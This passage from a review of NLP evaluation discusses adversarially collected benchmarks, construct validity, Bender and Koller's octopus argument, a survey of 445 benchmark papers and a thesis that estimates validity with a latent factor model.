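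Bowman's other objection is that paying people to find a model's errors does nothing to keep the items close to the task, so the data can drift arbitrarily far from it. The writers target the model's weaknesses. Numbers and quantities played a part in 38% of the first-round items that Nie and colleagues analysed, and that share fell by more than half by the third round. Both rounds test inference, but a model that is bad at arithmetic would lose far more accuracy on the first than on the third, for reasons unrelated to how often people need to reason about numbers. Bowman still considers the method a promising way to find problems in a model's behaviour.

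Kiela and colleagues accept much of this. They call unnatural data "a real risk" and recommend combining adversarial items with ordinary ones, preferably ones that people wrote for their own purposes. They propose using several models with different designs as adversaries, so that a dataset does not depend too much on one. They would also test each new model on every earlier round and on good fixed test sets, perhaps giving recent rounds more weight. They concede that nobody can guarantee that today's adversaries will produce useful tests for models that do not exist yet.

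They also defend the emphasis on failures, because the worst case interests them more than average performance when people may use these models in critical systems. This is a good reason to search for a system's errors before using it, but a weaker reason to reuse those errors as a benchmark, because a RoBERTa model of 2019 and a model of 2026 have different worst cases. Researchers would have to run a new round against a new model to measure its worst case.

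Contrast sets avoid this dependence on an adversary because the experts who write them do not look at any model's answers. Each edited item also has an original to compare it with, so if a model fails only the edit, the changed words are the likely reason. A wrong answer on Adversarial NLI could come from the vocabulary, a missing fact, a difficult passage or an error in the label. Adversarial writing, however, can uncover weaknesses that no expert thought to test.

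### Adversarial selection in 2026

Researchers still choose test items by whether existing models fail them. In Kelly and colleagues' *Humanity's First Exam*, a seed prompt qualified if any of five leading models failed it at least once in four attempts. Yet the best five models tested still got at least 96% of single attempts right.

The selection rule partly explains these high scores. If each of the five models answered wrongly at random on 3% of its attempts, 46% of candidate prompts would get at least one wrong answer in 20 attempts (1 − 0.97²⁰) and pass the rule without exposing any specific weakness. One wrong answer was also enough for an item to qualify in Adversarial NLI, but the models it used were much weaker, and the writers kept changing the hypothesis until a model failed.

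*BenchMarker*, the audit of multiple-choice tests, uses models more narrowly, to flag items that they can answer from the options alone by a shortcut. An item that models can answer only by reading the question stays in the test, even if they answer it easily. AFLite would probably remove many such items, because its classifiers take the whole item as input and any correct prediction makes the item more likely to be removed, whatever the reason for it.

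## What benchmarks claim to measure: arguments and surveys

A benchmark item can be hard for every current model and still not test language understanding. Anyone who reads a score as evidence of understanding needs a reason to think the items measure it, and researchers often give none. Schlangen (2020), in *Targeting the Benchmark*, describes a common pattern in which one group publishes a dataset it considers challenging, other groups raise the score, and the field moves on. Researchers usually don't say why a higher score is progress, or towards what.

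### Construct validity and its parts

Psychologists use the term *construct* for something they want to measure but cannot observe directly, such as openness to experience. A test has construct validity to the degree that its scores support claims about the construct. Language understanding is also a construct, and four kinds of evidence matter most for judging the construct validity of benchmarks.

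- Content validity depends on whether the items cover every important part of the ability. GLUE does poorly here, according to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, because its tasks leave out pragmatics, the way context affects what a speaker means.
- Predictive validity depends on whether scores forecast performance later or in other settings. SQuAD scores predicted fairly well how models would rank on questions about Amazon reviews, but overstated how well they would do.
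- Convergent validity requires a score to agree with other accepted measures of the same ability. Subramonian, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *It Takes Two to Tango*, give the example of automatic scores for translations and summaries, which often disagree with human judgments of quality.
- Discriminant validity requires that a score not reflect something else, such as another ability or a shortcut. Subramonian and colleagues cite HANS, which exposed NLI models that relied on surface rules.

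Validity also depends on what someone concludes from a score. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, illustrate this with GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions on which experts with doctorates score 65%. They judge that a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions of this kind in biology, physics and chemistry. They consider it weaker evidence that the model can answer specialised science questions in general, and little support for claims about general reasoning.

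These ratings are subjective, as Salaudeen and colleagues say, but the second one fits Chandak and colleagues' finding that models did worse on GPQA Diamond without the answer options. By the same reasoning, 90% accuracy on SNLI supports little more than a claim about sentence pairs that the same workers might have written.

### Whether a finite dataset can stand for understanding

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, by Raji, Bender and colleagues, argues that no dataset can measure general language understanding. The title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything, then opens a door labelled "Everything Else" and finds himself outside.

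"AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" argues that GLUE's tasks are about as haphazard as the rooms of the museum in the Sesame Street book its title alludes to, which claims to hold everything in the world. GLUE's makers gathered 30 proposals through an informal survey of colleagues, then narrowed them down mainly on practical grounds, such as licences, data formats and whether models still had room to improve. They did not base the choice on a theory of what understanding requires.

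In their view, choosing the tasks more carefully would not be enough. Understanding a text takes knowledge of the language and of the world. Knowledge of the language is fairly self-contained, so a test of it might carry over from one kind of text to another, but knowledge of the world is open-ended. A listener also has to work out what the speaker has in mind, which text-only tasks cannot test thoroughly.

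Averaging scores across tasks adds to the problem, because the same accuracy can be good enough for one task and too low for another. Raji and colleagues quote the machine learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff, who pointed out that 80% accuracy might be enough for classifying irises but not for deciding which mushrooms to eat.

They would keep benchmarks for specific tasks with a clear purpose, as researchers did for speech recognition and machine translation in the 1980s, and study broader abilities through systematic test suites, audits and error analysis. They reject expanding general benchmarks because adding more tasks would not make them complete.

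A dataset's finite size is not a decisive objection by itself, because a pollster can learn about millions of voters from a random sample of a thousand. However, a random sample has to be drawn from a defined population. Researchers can describe one for questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, but nobody has described one for language understanding as a whole. The argument is therefore strong against the label "general language understanding" and much weaker against a benchmark with a narrower purpose.

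### Four criteria for repairing benchmarks

Bowman and George Dahl had defended benchmarks of this narrower kind earlier in 2021, ones that aim to measure how well a model understands everyday text within one task, language variety and subject area. They concede that nobody can prove in general that a benchmark measures its task. But researchers can only test models on concrete benchmarks, so Bowman and Dahl see "no choice but to strengthen the correspondence" between benchmark and task. They propose four criteria for benchmarks.

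1. Good performance should imply robust performance on the task in the same subject area. The items should cover the full range of language used there, test all the relevant skills, and have so few artifacts that a model cannot approach human accuracy in any other way.
2. The labels should be correct and unambiguous. Most Americans would say that "Ed ate a burrito" does not entail "Ed ate a sandwich", but some officials have argued that it does. A model can learn from the training data which answer annotators usually prefer, and so outscore people who simply give their own judgment.
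3. The test set should be large enough to detect any difference between models that matters.
4. The benchmark should reveal harmful social biases and should not reward models for having them.

The third criterion becomes more demanding as models improve. Going from 80% to 81% removes one error in twenty, and so does going from 98% to 98.1%. Bowman and Dahl say that detecting the second improvement takes about a hundred times as many items. That is probably too high. If each model answers its own random sample of items, the number required is roughly proportional to

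p(1 − p) / d²,

where p is the accuracy and d the difference to detect. This gives 0.16/0.01² = 1,600 in the first case and 0.0196/0.001² = 19,600 in the second, or about 12 times as many. When both models answer the same items, the factor reaches 100 only if they disagree with each other as often at 98% as they did at 80%. Even so, SNLI's 10,000 test items would be too few to detect the smaller improvement reliably.

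The first criterion is the hardest to meet, and Bowman and Dahl know of no simple test for it. They find a weakness in every common source of items. Questions from a product's users reflect what those users think it can do. Crowd workers tend to write repetitive, easy items, and adversarial selection can remove items that test skills the adversary model already has. Experts favour phenomena that researchers already study, which suits a diagnostic set like HANS but not a benchmark meant to set priorities for the field. Bowman and Dahl believe that no benchmark for a difficult, broad task met all four criteria when they wrote.

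### Whether researchers agree on the tasks

A benchmark can test "all the relevant skills" only if people agree on what those skills are. Subramonian and colleagues object that Bowman and Dahl take this agreement for granted. Subramonian's team asked 46 NLP practitioners, 32 of them academic researchers, how clearly and consistently the field defines eight tasks. Participants rated only the tasks they knew, on a scale from 1 to 6.

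| Task | Ratings | Average clarity |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 30 | 3.93 |
| Sentiment analysis | 46 | 4.28 |
| Summarization | 32 | 4.5 |
| Question answering | 39 | 4.85 |
| Dependency parsing (which words depend on which) | 18 | 4.89 |
| Coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing) | 18 | 5.17 |
| Recognising names of people, places and so on | 34 | 5.18 |
| Machine translation | 34 | 5.26 |

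NLI, the task that SNLI, MultiNLI and HANS test, came last, with ratings from 2 to 6, though its average is still above the middle of the scale. The gap between NLI and sentiment analysis could easily be due to chance, but the 1.33-point gap between NLI and translation is unlikely to be.

Subramonian and colleagues separate disagreements about what a task is from disagreements about how well a benchmark measures it. A model might guess from world knowledge that a judge "was aware of the dismissing." Whether this is an inference or a shortcut depends on how one defines NLI, so better data collection would not settle the disagreement.

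Translation has the opposite problem. Participants thought the field defined it well but had a low opinion of the metrics that score it.

The survey measured impressions of clarity and did not compare people's definitions. It also overrepresented English speakers, and probably people in the United States.

### Whether text alone can convey meaning

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a language model, which they define as any system trained only to predict text, has "a priori no way to learn meaning". They take meaning to be the relation between a linguistic form, such as a written sentence, and the communicative intent behind it, and the model's training data contain only forms. If they are right, no benchmark score could show that such a model had learned meaning, however well the benchmark's test items were designed.

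Bender and Koller illustrate this with a thought experiment, which Guerzhoy (2024) retells in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*. Two people on land exchange messages in Morse code through an undersea cable. An intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns so well that its replies pass for a person's. But it has never observed anything the messages are about, and they expect more complicated questions to reveal that it isn't a person.

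In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman replies that the argument works for some common definitions of meaning but not all. If meaning connects language to a reality outside language, a system that deals only with language has no access to it. The conclusion does not follow if meaning also includes how words relate to one another, as some philosophers hold.

Bowman also objects that other researchers cite Bender and Koller as if they had found that current models exploit biased patterns. Bender and Koller argued from principle, and their conclusion does not depend on whether models use shortcuts. By their definition, a model trained only on text would lack meaning even if it passed every contrast set. BERT's failures on HANS do not support their thesis either, because further training on text alone corrected many of them.

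Another reply, from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), is that the octopus could learn to associate words with digital images, sound and sensor readings if the cable carried those too. It might still struggle to get enough data, but that would be a practical limit and perhaps not a fundamental one. The report interprets Bender and Koller as allowing for this.

This reply has become more important because the leading models of 2026 can process images, so the strict argument about text-only training no longer applies to them. It is less clear whether images help with the other half of the definition, since a photo of a dog does not show why someone mentioned the dog.

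The octopus thought experiment is also of limited use as a practical test. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) finds that it has severe drawbacks similar to those of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine's replies from a person's.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters* (November 2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues reported how often benchmark makers address validity. They searched 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 for new benchmarks that test language models. A language model did the first screening, and 29 experts then selected and reviewed 445 papers.

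| What the papers did | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2 |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4 |
| Compared it with benchmarks of similar abilities | 35.2 |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4 |
| Compared it with a more realistic setting | 31.2 |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0 |

The reviewers considered 47.8% of the definitions contested, so only about 41% of all the papers gave a widely accepted one (0.782 × 0.522). The 53.4% with evidence of validity is a generous count because it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Few of the papers used statistical tests, so readers of most of them cannot tell whether a small lead is more than chance.

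Several of the eight recommendations by Bean and colleagues concern rewording. They advise developers to include items that test known sensitivities of language models, such as sensitivity to changes in the input. Exams for people rarely ask the same question in several phrasings, so a benchmark built from exams will miss this weakness. They also suggest testing separately whether a model can follow the required answer format, so that a formatting mistake does not count as a lack of the ability being tested.

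They apply their advice to GSM8K, which they call a generally valid test of school mathematics but weaker evidence for claims about "logical reasoning". They suggest adding reworded questions and questions that developers keep private. Faghih and colleagues' results support adding reworded questions, since every model they tested failed some rewordings of GSM8K problems it had solved in the original wording.

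The reviewers' judgments were not very consistent. Two people reviewed each of 46 papers, and their mean agreement was 0.524 on a scale called the Brennan–Prediger kappa,

κ = (a − 1/q) / (1 − 1/q),

where a is the share of matching answers and q the number of possible answers. Perfect agreement gives 1 and random answers give about 0. On a yes/no question, 0.524 means that two reviewers agreed about 76% of the time. Most of the other papers had only one main reviewer, so the percentages in the table are rougher than their decimals suggest.

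The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and SNLI and SQuAD are too old to be in it. The review records what papers reported, and a benchmark can be valid even if its makers never argued that it was.

### Estimating validity from scores

Researchers can also look for validity in the scores themselves. If two benchmarks both measure mathematical ability, models that do well on one should do well on the other, and their scores should agree more with each other than with scores on a geography quiz. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis that appeared online in February 2026, tried to measure such patterns with a latent factor model,

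x = Lf + e.

For each language model, x lists its test scores, f lists its levels of a few hidden abilities, and e lists the errors specific to each test. The matrix L gives the weight of each ability in each test. Tests of the same ability should have large weights for that ability, and other tests should have small weights for it.

Larger language models do better on almost all tasks, so the main ability found in such an analysis may reflect little more than model size. Kearns therefore let the hidden abilities depend on the logarithm of a model's number of parameters. He also rescaled the scores to allow for an S-shaped relationship between ability and accuracy. The data came from 4,395 open models and 19 groups of questions in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning problems.

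In the ordinary analysis, one factor explained 72% of the tests' shared variance. In Kearns's model, the two largest factors explained 41% and 36%, and Kearns concludes that the single dominant factor mostly reflected size. But a version that rescaled the scores but left out size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%, so the rescaling seems to explain the change. Adding size improved two measures that weigh fit against complexity (AIC and BIC) but made the overall fit slightly worse.

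Kearns then hid one group of questions at a time and predicted the best models' scores on it. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for an existing method that also estimates abilities from scores. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and one group of questions accounted for about 70% of it. The thesis offers a method for studying validity but no good evidence yet that its estimates predict scores better than the existing method's.

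The sample is also less varied than its size suggests, because many open models are slightly modified copies of others. An earlier study of the same leaderboard cut 3,862 models to 591 for this reason, while Kearns dropped only models with missing results.

Correlations between tests also cannot rule out a shortcut that the tests share. SNLI and MultiNLI scores could correlate because crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for both in much the same way, and researchers might then label the resulting factor "inference". To distinguish the shortcut from inference, they would have to include tests on which the shortcut fails, such as HANS or contrast sets. All of Kearns's tests are multiple-choice, so skill at choosing between options could likewise be mistaken for a reasoning ability.
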